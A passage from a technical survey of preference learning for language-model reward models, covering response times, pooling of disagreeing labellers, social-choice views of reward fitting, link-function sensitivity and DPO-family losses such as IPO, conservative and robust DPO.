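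In another test, the threshold model made 282 ranking errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a standard Bradley–Terry model, and the average gap between the two rewards in its errors was 87% smaller. The lower number of errors is more convincing than the smaller gap, because each model has its own reward scale and the penalty on thresholds probably keeps the threshold model's scale small.

### Whether asymmetric thresholds reveal loss aversion

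Afsharrad and colleagues also compared two versions of the threshold model. In the symmetric version, "much better" and "much worse" start at equal distances from zero, so it has three free thresholds. The asymmetric version learns all six separately. The symmetric version scored higher in 10 of the 12 combinations, and its average score across all 12 was 3.5 percentage points higher.

They suggest that this reflects a symmetry in human preferences. But the asymmetric version can also represent symmetric thresholds, and its three extra numbers are unlikely to cause much overfitting on a dataset of thousands of comparisons. Some of the difference may come from how easily each version trains, or from chance, since every run used the same random seed. The fitted thresholds would be better evidence of symmetry than benchmark scores.

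Afsharrad and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure loss aversion, which they mention as a possible source of asymmetry. The sign of a grade records only whether the first or the second answer won, so "the first is much better" and "the second is much worse" are the same judgement. If labellers judge each answer against the other, loss aversion multiplies every gap by the same factor, and the thresholds stay symmetric. An asymmetry would show that labellers treat the two positions differently, for instance because they favour whichever answer they read first. If the developer shuffles the positions at random after labelling, that asymmetry disappears too.

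If labellers used the first answer as their reference point, loss aversion would make them feel a second answer's shortfall more strongly than an equal improvement. With $\lambda = 2.25$, the threshold for calling the first answer much better would fall from 3 to 1.33, while the threshold for calling it much worse would stay at $-3$. A simple preference of 0.5 units for the first answer would instead lower both thresholds by 0.5, to 2.5 and $-3.5$. A researcher could look for these patterns in data that kept the order in which labellers saw the answers, ideally with that order assigned at random.

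### Response times and drift diffusion

Labelling software can easily record how long each choice takes. Psychologists often explain these times with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978. In this model, the judge accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better. The total starts at zero and drifts at an average rate $v$, with random fluctuations of variance 1 per unit of time. The judge picks the first option when the total reaches $+a$ and the second when it reaches $-a$. The drift $v$ represents the utility gap, and the distance $a$ represents how much evidence the judge wants before deciding.

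Ignoring the time gives the logistic link exactly. If $E$ is the accumulated evidence, the average of $e^{-2vE}$ stays constant as evidence comes in, because the drift and the noise cancel. It starts at 1. At the end, $E$ is $a$ with probability $p$ and $-a$ with probability $1-p$, so

$$1 = p\,e^{-2va} + (1-p)\,e^{2va}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \sigma(2av).$$

The rationality parameter is therefore $2a$, and a judge who waits for more evidence is more reliable.

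The average time follows from the same quantities. Evidence grows by $v$ per unit of time on average, and its average final value is $a(2p-1)$, so the mean decision time is

$$\bar T = \frac{a\,(2p-1)}{v}.$$

A large gap makes the evidence reach a boundary sooner, so quick choices signal strong preferences. Rearranging the formula gives $v/a = (2p-1)/\bar T$, so decision time still indicates the size of the gap when the choice rate is close to 100%. The table shows the predictions if a toss-up takes 10 seconds on average. Its last column is derived from the model's Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can estimate a quantity. It assumes that $a$ is known and that the recorded times include only decision time.

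| Gap in log-odds | Choice rate | Mean decision time | Plain choices worth one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 s | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 s | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.6 s | 1.8 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 4.8 s | 6.8 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 3.3 s | 34 |

For a gap of $g$, the last column equals $\sinh(g)/g$. Times add almost nothing for close pairs but a great deal for one-sided ones.

Shen Li and colleagues used the same relationship in 2024 to estimate utilities from both choices and response times. In simulations based on three datasets of real decisions, their method found the best option faster than methods using choices alone. In 2025, Ayush Sawarni, Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar and Vasilis Syrgkanis extended the idea to training reward models. They proved that for linear rewards, the error from learning from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially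 if the learner also uses response times. Their experiments on preferences between images confirmed the advantage. Response times may also help when people disagree, which is a separate problem from measuring one judge's certainty.

In principle, response times could distinguish a noisy judge from a small gap in utility. Extra noise in the evidence makes choices less consistent, but it also makes the accumulated evidence reach a boundary sooner, so the ratio $(2p-1)/\bar T$ stays equal to $v/a$. This works only if $a$ is the same throughout. If a conscientious labeller's $a is twice that of a hasty colleague with the same values, their ratio is half as large, and they appear to have weaker preferences.

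Comparing chatbot answers also takes much longer than choosing between snacks or pictures, and most of that time is spent reading. Suppose a developer wants to tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 6. If the recorded times excluded reading, about 25 judgements of each pair would separate the average times by two standard errors. Using choice rates alone, the developer would need about 330. If the times included reading, and reading time had a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the developer would need about 1,400, so times would be less useful than choices. Long answers would also look closer in quality than they are, because people take longer to read them.

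Interruptions cause a similar error. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the labeller spends an extra minute on the phone during one judgement in five. The choices still imply a gap of 2, but the ratio of choices to times implies 0.8. Difficult questions can also mislead, since checking a proof may take ten minutes even when the error, once found, makes it obvious which answer is better. Developers could reduce these problems by letting labellers read both answers before the clock starts, though many will have made up their minds by then.

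## One reward fitted to many people

Preference datasets pool judgements from many people. Fitting one reward to the pooled data treats every disagreement as noise around a shared utility, but people also disagree because they want different things. Even if each person's judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the pooled judgements generally do not, and the best-fitting reward can rank one answer above another that has higher average utility across those people.

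### How pooling hides strong preferences

Suppose that 70% of people favour answer A by a utility gap of 1 and 30% favour B by a gap of 4. The first group picks A 73.1% of the time and the second group 1.8% of the time, so A's share of all comparisons is

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 = 0.517.$$

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores A 0.07 higher than B, but the average gap is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$, which favours B.

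The result would not change if the minority cared even more. Its members already pick B almost every time, and if they always picked it, A would still win 51.2% of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) generalize this example in *The Sign Estimator* and point out that the population's loss can grow without limit while the fitted model still ranks A higher.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens, which limits how much a strong preference can change the choice rate. If people's choices followed a linear link that reached certainty at a gap of 5, the pooled rate would depend only on the average gap, and B would win 55% of comparisons. Noisier choices would also reduce this effect, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. If everyone's rationality parameter fell from 1 to 0.25, B would win 52.6% of comparisons.

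As with a wrong link, the mismatch only shows up with three or more answers. Suppose half of the population puts A two units above B and B two units above C, while the other half is indifferent among all three. In the pooled data, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two rates predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true rate is 74%.

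Pooling people's preferences can produce a cycle. For example, three equal groups might rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, with neighbouring answers three units of utility apart. The pooled choices then favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each 64% of the time. No single utility function can reproduce these choices under any link, although each person's own utilities are consistent.

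Aouad and colleagues also show that the standard fit gives the least influence to the people who are surest of what they want. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features and that the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of people's weights in which each person counts according to the variance of their choices, $p(1-p)$. This variance falls from 0.197 at a utility gap of 1 to 0.018 at a gap of 4.

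### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues' remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the logistic loss with

$$\mathcal{L}(u) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(u(y_1)-u(y_2)\big)\big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the person picks $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Each comparison adds $-1$ if the reward ranks the chosen answer higher and $+1$ if it ranks it lower, however large the gap.

The method assumes that people's utilities are symmetric around the average, so that any pattern of deviations from it is as common as the opposite pattern. Normally distributed utilities, which economists often assume, are symmetric in this way. If two answers have the same average utility, everyone who favours the first by some amount has a counterpart who favours the second by the same amount, and the choices split evenly. Raising the first answer's average utility moves everyone's preference towards it,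 so more than half of people choose it. The majority's choice therefore always has the higher average utility.

The 70/30 population does not meet this condition. Its average gap is $-0.5$, with 70% of people 1.5 units above that average and 30% 3.5 units below it. The sign estimator therefore also ranks A first.

For a single pair, the sign estimator and the standard fit always agree on the winner. They can differ when a reward model with limited flexibility ranks many pairs. Because pooling distorts some choice rates more than others, the reward that best fits all the rates under the logistic loss may put some pairs in the wrong order. The sign loss uses only the order within each pair, which pooling preserves if the population is symmetric.

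The method's drawback is that it ignores the size of the gaps. When utility is a weighted sum of features, the method recovers the average weights up to a common scale, so a developer can still learn the ratios between gaps. For more general utilities, Aouad and colleagues prove only that it recovers the right order. The error in the weights shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The loss is also a step function, which gradient descent can't minimize directly because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The researchers therefore approximate the step with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training.

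The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a utility to each persona and treated the average as the truth. The angle between the learned weights and the true average weights fell from 63° with the standard fit to 41° with the sign estimator, and the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. The method assumes a symmetric population, and the simulated one wasn't symmetric, so the method tolerates some violation of that assumption. But a single language model supplied all the preferences, and an error of 41° is still large.

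### Response times when people differ

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use decision times to recover the average utility without assuming symmetry. They assume that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model, with a personal drift $v_i$ but the same decision boundary $a$. Their estimate of the average drift is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_a(t_i),$$

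where $z_i$ is $+1$ if person $i$ picks the first answer and $-1$ if they pick the second, and $w_a(t_i)$ is a weight that depends on how long they took. The researchers derive the one smooth weighting function that makes $z_i\,w_a(t_i)$ equal a person's drift on average, whatever that drift is. Averaging over people therefore gives the average drift, even if each person makes only one choice and remains anonymous.

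Fast choices get much more weight than slow ones. If a toss-up takes 10 seconds on average, a choice made in 2 seconds counts as a log-odds gap of about 8, one made in 5 seconds as a gap of 2, and one made in 10 seconds as a gap of 0.3. In the 70/30 example, the majority's choices average $+1$ and the minority's $-4$, so the estimate correctly favours B by 0.5. If the boundary were known, about 300 timed choices would put this lead two standard errors from zero. The ratio of choice rate to average time is simpler and works for one judge, but it would still favour A here because it always has the same sign as the majority's preference.

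Researchers can estimate the boundary from how rare very fast choices are, since a higher boundary makes them rarer even for people with strong preferences. But, like the simpler ratio, this method gives wrong results if people differ in how much evidence they want or if the recorded times include time spent reading.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between less money today and more money later. They compared each estimate with the average of preferences fitted separately to each person. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to this average was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without, so both estimates were close, at angles of roughly 4° and 6.5° from the average. The method has not yet been tested on comparisons of chatbot answers, where people's values may differ more and standard datasets do not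 record response times.

### The fitted reward as a voting rule

When people disagree, fitting one reward to their preferences amounts to holding an election among answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random competing answer. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

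The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum of the logistic loss, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its competitors, must equal its actual win rate. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted win rate, so answers that win more often must have higher rewards. This result depends on the link because, for a general link $F$, the loss weights each difference between a predicted and an actual rate by $F'/[F(1-F)]$, which is constant only for the logistic. A developer who switches to the probit may therefore also change which answer gets the highest reward when people disagree.

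The Borda ranking depends on which answers are compared. Suppose people make almost no errors, and 60% rank three answers A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, averaging 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C, which nobody prefers to B, it would rank A first. Near-copies of an answer can have a similar effect, and Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many such copies.

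Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, so A would come first. It also discards any remaining information about how strong or widespread the preference was.

### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's distortion. This is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population. They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and give everyone the same rationality parameter $\kappa$. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

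$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

even with unlimited people. The standard reward fit can do worse, but its distortion is at most the square of this number if training has no drift penalty.

| $\kappa$ | How often people pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for the standard fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
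| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

To see why some loss is unavoidable, let $\kappa$ be 5 and suppose that 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. Yet it wins almost exactly 50% of its comparisons. A tiny change in the group sizes would make the split exactly even, and it would then be impossible to tell from the choices which answer is special.

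Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It fits no reward and instead looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy within the drift limit.

A drift limit can make the standard method much worse. Again let $\kappa$ be 5, and suppose that 97% of people value answer C at 1, D at 0.2 and E at 0, while 3% value only E, at 1. Against C, E wins 3.6% of the time and D wins 3.2%. If almost all the data are comparisons with C, the reward model ranks E above D. If the reference policy hardly ever produces C, the drift limit keeps C rare, so training favours E over D, even though E's average utility is 0.03 and D's is 0.194. In examples of this kind, the distortion grows exponentially with $\kappa$.

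The example depends on comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's outputs. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When the compared answers come from the reference policy, RLHF with clipped rewards matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. This is a reason to collect comparisons on the model's own outputs, as many developers already do for the first round of training.

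These bounds describe worst cases, and a typical population may lose far less. A ratio of utilities also depends on where zero is set, so Gölz and colleagues need the scale from 0 to 1 for the ratio to be meaningful.

### Whether average utility is the right target

In all of these results, a departure from average utility counts as an error. The usual defence of average utility as the target is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, cited in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026). Under the theorem, if society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and an equal-weighted average requires measuring everyone's utility in a common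 unit.

Choices do not supply that unit. In the 70/30 example, the minority might care four times as much as the majority, or it might care equally but judge four times as precisely. In the second case, the average gap is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ in favour of A, so the standard fit was right. Echenique and colleagues argue that response times make strengths comparable, citing work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers on how comparable utilities avoid Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting. Response times add information, but comparing strengths this way still requires assuming that one unit of drift matters equally to everyone.

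Someone who rejects such comparisons might prefer majority rule. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use as one standard that training should rank a Condorcet winner first, meaning an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. They prove that the usual reward fit does this when each pair has a single label, and they recommend majority-vote labels when pairs have several. But with one label per pair, the "majority" is one person, so the winner in the dataset may not be the answer most people prefer.

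If a developer asked people how strongly they felt and averaged the replies, anyone could gain influence by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that majority rule removes this incentive by reducing each person's preferences to a vote on each question. But majority rule also gives a mild preference for a joke the same weight as a serious objection to it. Their framework can instead maximise average utility while limiting how much any person or group may lose. This could protect the minority in the 70/30 example, though a developer would still need to measure harm to set the limit.

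### Keeping several utilities

A mixture model avoids forcing everyone into one utility. With $K$ components, each with its own reward $r_k$ and share $\pi_k$, the choice probability is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(y_1) - r_k(y_2)\big).$$

The 70/30 population is a mixture with two components, and a cycle among three answers needs no special treatment.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this idea to language models' choices. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives and people in Moral Machine dilemmas, where a runaway car must hit one person or another. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

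The researchers first tested whether any single utility with independent, identically distributed noise could explain the choices. Under such a model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly all cases, the choices violated this condition more than chance would explain, and the violations remained significant with the wording and order held fixed.

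They then fitted a mixture of up to five components, each with its own rate of random choices, and tested its predictions on pairs left out of training. The mixture's squared error was no higher than that of single-utility models in most combinations of model and task. The gains were largest for half-lives and Moral Machine dilemmas and small or absent for jokes and populations. One component was effectively enough in about a third of the combinations.

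When fitted to human answers to the Moral Machine, the mixture had three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, a view that a single ranking would have hidden. The third, with 15%, had no clear interpretation.

A component does not necessarily represent a set of values, though. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver third among the cities in two components and 41st in the main one, which looks more like an error about Denver than a difference in values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a mixture from correlated noise. In tests on synthetic data, their method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, and several of the fits to real models needed all five.

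Mixtures also need more data, because each component is fitted to only part of the sample. A single pooled choice rate of 51.7% fits the 70/30 population and a population in which everyone favours A by 0.07 equally well. Repeated judgements from the same person help to distinguish the two populations. If the two groups' utilities were already known, someone who picked B in three similar comparisons would have a 95% chance of belonging to the minority, compared with 61% after one. This requires developers to record who gave each label, which anonymous datasets do not allow.

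Adding components to a mixture model can make the result worse. Aouad and colleagues fitted mixtures to their simulated personas, with five judgements per sampled person. Two components improved on the standard fit, but three and five did worse than two. The sign estimator did better than all of them without using information about who made each judgement.

A fitted mixture also gives the developer several rewards without specifying how to combine them. Averaging them brings back the problem of comparing strengths, since each component has its own unit. A developer could instead give each user answers suited to their own group. This avoids the comparison when an answer affects only that user, but it doesn't settle what the model should do when one answer affects everyone, as in the Moral Machine.

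## What a wrong link does to the trained model

Pooled judgements from people who disagree do not follow a logistic link, and a single judge's may not either. A developer who assumes a logistic link may still learn a reward that ranks the answers correctly, but some gaps between rewards will be too large and others too small. These errors tend to be largest where almost all labellers agree. The training loss also matters, because several popular methods minimise a loss that does not come from any link.

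### Sensitivity to near-certain preferences

Suppose labellers compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, and B beats C 1% of the time. If A beats B 99% of the time, the two utility gaps cancel and every link predicts that A beats C half the time. If A beats B 99.5% of the time, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 67% of the time, the probit 60% and the Cauchy 99%.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse how quickly such predictions change. Let $d_{AB}$ and $d_{AC}$ be the utility gaps and $F'$ the slope of the link. Then

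$$\frac{\partial p_{AC}}{\partial p_{AB}} = \frac{F'(d_{AC})}{F'(d_{AB})}.$$

As the probability that A beats B approaches 1, the link flattens and the denominator shrinks towards zero. If A and C are nearly evenly matched, the numerator stays large, so the ratio has no upper limit. Xu and Kankanhalli prove this for any smooth, strictly increasing link that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. The logistic link has slope $p(1-p)$, so in the example the ratio is $0.25/0.0099$, or about 25. The table compares it with the other links.

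| Link | Change in A against C per point of change in A against B | A beats C if A beats B 98% | A beats C if A beats B 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 point | 49% | 50.5% |
| Probit | 15 points | 39% | 60% |
| Logistic | 25 points | 33% | 67% |
| Laplace | 50 points | 25% | 75% |
| Cauchy | about 1,000 points | 2% | 99% |

Even the right link gives unreliable predictions here. If the 99% comes from 200 judgements, its standard error is 0.7 percentage points, which becomes about 18 points in the logistic prediction for A against C. An estimate from 100 direct comparisons of A and C would have a standard error of 5 points.

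The problem arises only when two strong preferences point in opposite directions. Under Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the logistic link, the ratio would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in only 0.3% if the two known rates were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But reward models often predict strong preferences. On 8,552 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia gave the chosen answer at least a 99% chance of winning in 21% of cases. A smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in 2%. Some of the Nvidia model's strong predictions were wrong, since it gave the rejected answer at least a 90% chance of winning in 18% of cases.

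In one example, a user asks for a poison that would make someone ill. The Nvidia model gives a 99.9% probability that a reply asking why the user wants to know is better than a detailed harmful answer. Adding "I'm not sure I want to tell you" to the good reply lowers this probability only to 98.2%. Against a shorter harmful answer, the same addition lowers it from 95% to 44%. The addition cuts the reply's reward by 3.3 units, which changes a probability near 100% only slightly. The error is in the reward for the reworded reply, but a developer who compared that reply only with the detailed harmful answer would hardly notice.

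To test for the same sensitivity in language models, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The rate at which the second beat the third varied from one model to the next, from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and the data never compared the first with the third. They then asked each trained model 200 times which animal it preferred. A fairly small change in the data sometimes moved a model from almost never naming an animal to almost always naming it. The answers changed more gradually when the first animal beat the second in 50% of comparisons instead of 99%.

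These swings only partly support the theory. Under the logistic link, the first animal should already beat the third 84% of the time when the second beats the third 5% of the time, so most of the predicted rise happens within the first step. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some large swings occurred outside the sensitive region, and suggest that biases in the language model or difficulties in optimisation caused them. Another likely cause is their drift coefficient of 0.1. If the reference policy gave both answers equally often and training fully converged, DPO with this coefficient would turn a 60% majority into a policy that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, even though no preference was near-certain.

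Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must choose between modelling strong preferences faithfully, which makes predictions unstable for pairs that nobody compared, and weakening those preferences to make the predictions more stable. They suggest that the first option may suit a model used only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and the second a general-purpose model. The first suggestion calls for caution, because in the poison example the instability affected a refusal.

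They also argue that rankings of three or more answers are more robust than pairs. But they compare the probability of a complete ranking with the probability of a single choice, which are different quantities. In the ranking model they use, choices between pairs still follow Bradley–Terry and are just as sensitive. The more practical benefit of a ranking is that it includes a direct comparison of A and C.

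### Labels that never disagree

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair, so the recorded choice rate for each pair is 100%. Under the logistic link, no finite gap between two scores produces that rate. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that if a model can order every pair in a finite dataset correctly and scale up its scores freely, it can make every gap arbitrarily large and bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. They consider this desirable because the model then ranks every training pair correctly.

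In DPO, a wrong link also weakens the penalty on drift from the reference policy. The implied gap is $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the shift in log-odds from the reference policy. An infinite gap requires an infinite $\Delta$ for any $\beta$, so the probability of the rejected answer goes to zero. A larger $\beta$ lets the policy reach any given loss with less drift, but it doesn't limit the total drift.

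Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 to fix this. As Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, explain, IPO and DPO belong to a family of methods that maximise some function of the choice probability, minus the drift penalty. DPO uses the log-odds, which are infinite at 100%. IPO uses the probability itself, which is never more than 1. Its loss is

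$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

If a share $p$ of labellers pick the better answer, the average loss is lowest at

$$\Delta = \frac{2p-1}{2\beta}.$$

With unanimous labels and $\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta$ stops at 5, so a policy that initially gave both answers equal probability ends up favouring the chosen answer over the rejected one by 148 to 1. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 lowers this ratio to 2.7 to 1, so the drift penalty still limits the policy when all the labels agree.

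IPO's drawback is that it compresses strong preferences. When the choice rate rises from 90% to 99%, the gap more than doubles under the logistic link, but IPO's $\Delta$ grows by less than a quarter. If labellers follow the logistic link and the data contain enough judgements to show it, IPO discards information about how much better the best answers are.

### Losses that do not come from a link

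A link describes how people choose, while a loss determines what the training procedure penalises. Every link provides a loss, namely minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded choice. The reverse is not true. For a loss $\ell(g)$ to arise this way, the probabilities of the two possible choices must add up to one:

$$e^{-\ell(g)} + e^{-\ell(-g)} = 1.$$

A loss $\ell(g)$ on the utility gap $g$ between the chosen and rejected responses is the negative log-likelihood of a choice model only if $e^{-\ell(g)} + e^{-\ell(-g)} = 1$ at every gap, because the probabilities of the two possible choices must sum to 1. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-g)$, doesn't meet this condition. The sum is 0.74 at a gap of 0 and 1.05 at a gap of 2, and multiplying the loss by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't fix this. IPO's squared loss doesn't meet the condition either, because the sum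 goes to zero as the gap grows.

A loss still determines which gap a model learns from a given choice rate, so we can compare its effect with a link's. The table shows the gap that minimises the average loss on a single pair, as a multiple of the gap learned at a 60% choice rate.

| Loss | 60% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1 | 5.4 | 11.3 | no limit |
| Probit likelihood | 1 | 5.1 | 9.2 | no limit |
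| Squared (IPO) | 1 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model trained with the squared loss learns the same gaps as one trained with the linear link, but without the infinite penalty when people prefer the lower-scored option despite a gap beyond the ceiling. With the hinge loss, the model learns the same gap whether a bare majority or everyone prefers an option. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC-HF), which Yao Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a hinge loss.

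In 2024, Yunhao Tang and colleagues grouped these methods under the name generalized preference optimization (GPO). A GPO loss is any suitable convex function $f$ of DPO's implied gap $g$, and the logistic, squared and hinge losses are special cases. When the gap is small and $f$ is smooth,

$$f(g) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,g + \tfrac12 f''(0)\,g^2.$$

The second term pushes the policy towards the chosen answer, and the third pulls it back towards the reference policy, where $g = 0$. Smooth losses therefore behave alike early in training, while $g$ is near 0. When $g$ is large, the squared loss still pulls the policy back, but the logistic loss does not because it has almost no curvature there.

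*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the loss from the choice model completely. It builds on Leonard Savage's theory of proper losses, which a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probability. The framework has three components: a proper loss that defines the drift penalty, a function that turns utility gaps into choices, and a second proper loss that scores the predicted choices. DPO takes all three from the log loss and its matching logistic function. The choice function can also allow for people who decline to choose, in which case the two answers' chances of winning add up to less than one.

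In their main theorem, Zhou and colleagues prove that a training loss is compatible with any strictly increasing choice function if the loss keeps falling as the gap in favour of the chosen answer grows, because some proper loss always connects the two. They conclude that developers don't need a model of human choice to justify a training loss, and that the loss doesn't have to be convex.

But compatibility does not mean that training recovers the judge's utilities. A developer can choose a loss without a choice model, but still needs one to interpret the result. The connecting loss may use different curves for wins by the first and second answers, whereas DPO-style training applies the same curve to whichever answer won. Suppose a probit judge compares two pairs with utility gaps of 1 and 2, and picks the better answer 84.1% and 97.7% of the time. Training with the logistic loss on these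 choices gives gaps of 1.67 and 3.76, so the second gap is 2.25 times the first instead of twice as large.

The theorem excludes IPO, whose loss rises again when the policy favours the chosen answer too strongly. Zhou and colleagues warn that such losses can cause problems in optimisation. But when the labels are unanimous, this rise keeps the gap finite.

### Flipped labels

Suppose that recording errors reverse each label with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the answers. If labellers prefer an answer with probability $p$, it wins in the data with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. This is the lapse link with a lapse rate of $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a true rate of 90% becomes 82%, and a model trained with the logistic loss learns a gap of 1.52 instead of 2.20.

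Two variants of DPO use an estimate of $\varepsilon$. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g).$$

Robust DPO, which Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan introduced in 2024, subtracts the second term instead:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

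This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. The table compares the gaps that a model learns under each loss when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Loss | True rate 90%, many labels | Every recorded label agrees |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.52 | no limit |
| Conservative DPO | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 2.20 | no limit |
| Likelihood of the lapse link | 2.20 | no limit |

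Conservative DPO shrinks the gap further instead of undoing the flips, but it keeps the gap finite when labels never disagree. Robust DPO recovers the right gap when each pair has many labels, but with one label per pair its loss falls without limit and its gradient never shrinks to zero. A developer with such data would therefore need early stopping or some other restraint even more than with ordinary DPO. Both methods assume that flips are random, so neither corrects a bias that labellers share.

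Another approach uses a loss that levels off, which limits the influence of any single label. Mohri and Zhong discuss generalised cross-entropy, $(1-\sigma(g)^q)/q$, which classification researchers often prefer when labels are noisy. It approaches the logistic loss as $q$ goes to 0 and never exceeds $1/q$. With $q = 0.5$, a label that contradicts the model by 10 units has less than 1% of the influence it would have under the logistic loss. For any $q$ below 1, the gap learned from a choice rate is the ordinary log-odds divided by $1-q$, so the implied link is still logistic, but with a different unit. At $q = 1$ the loss has the same curve as KTO's, and any majority pushes the gap towards infinity.

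Zhou and colleagues tried a non-convex loss that levels off in a similar way. They used it to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared its answers on AlpacaEval 2 with those of a model trained on the exponential loss, $e^{-g}$. With ceilings of 10, 6 and 3 on the new loss, its model won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons, averaged over two runs. They didn't add flipped labels, so the results are little evidence of how the loss handles them. The exponential loss is also a weak baseline where labels are noisy, because it reacts to surprising labels far more strongly than DPO does.

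### Guarantees that do not assume Bradley–Terry

Mohri and Zhong ask whether a low training loss guarantees that a model ranks answers correctly. They let each pair have any choice rate, so their results require neither a logistic link nor a single utility behind the choices.

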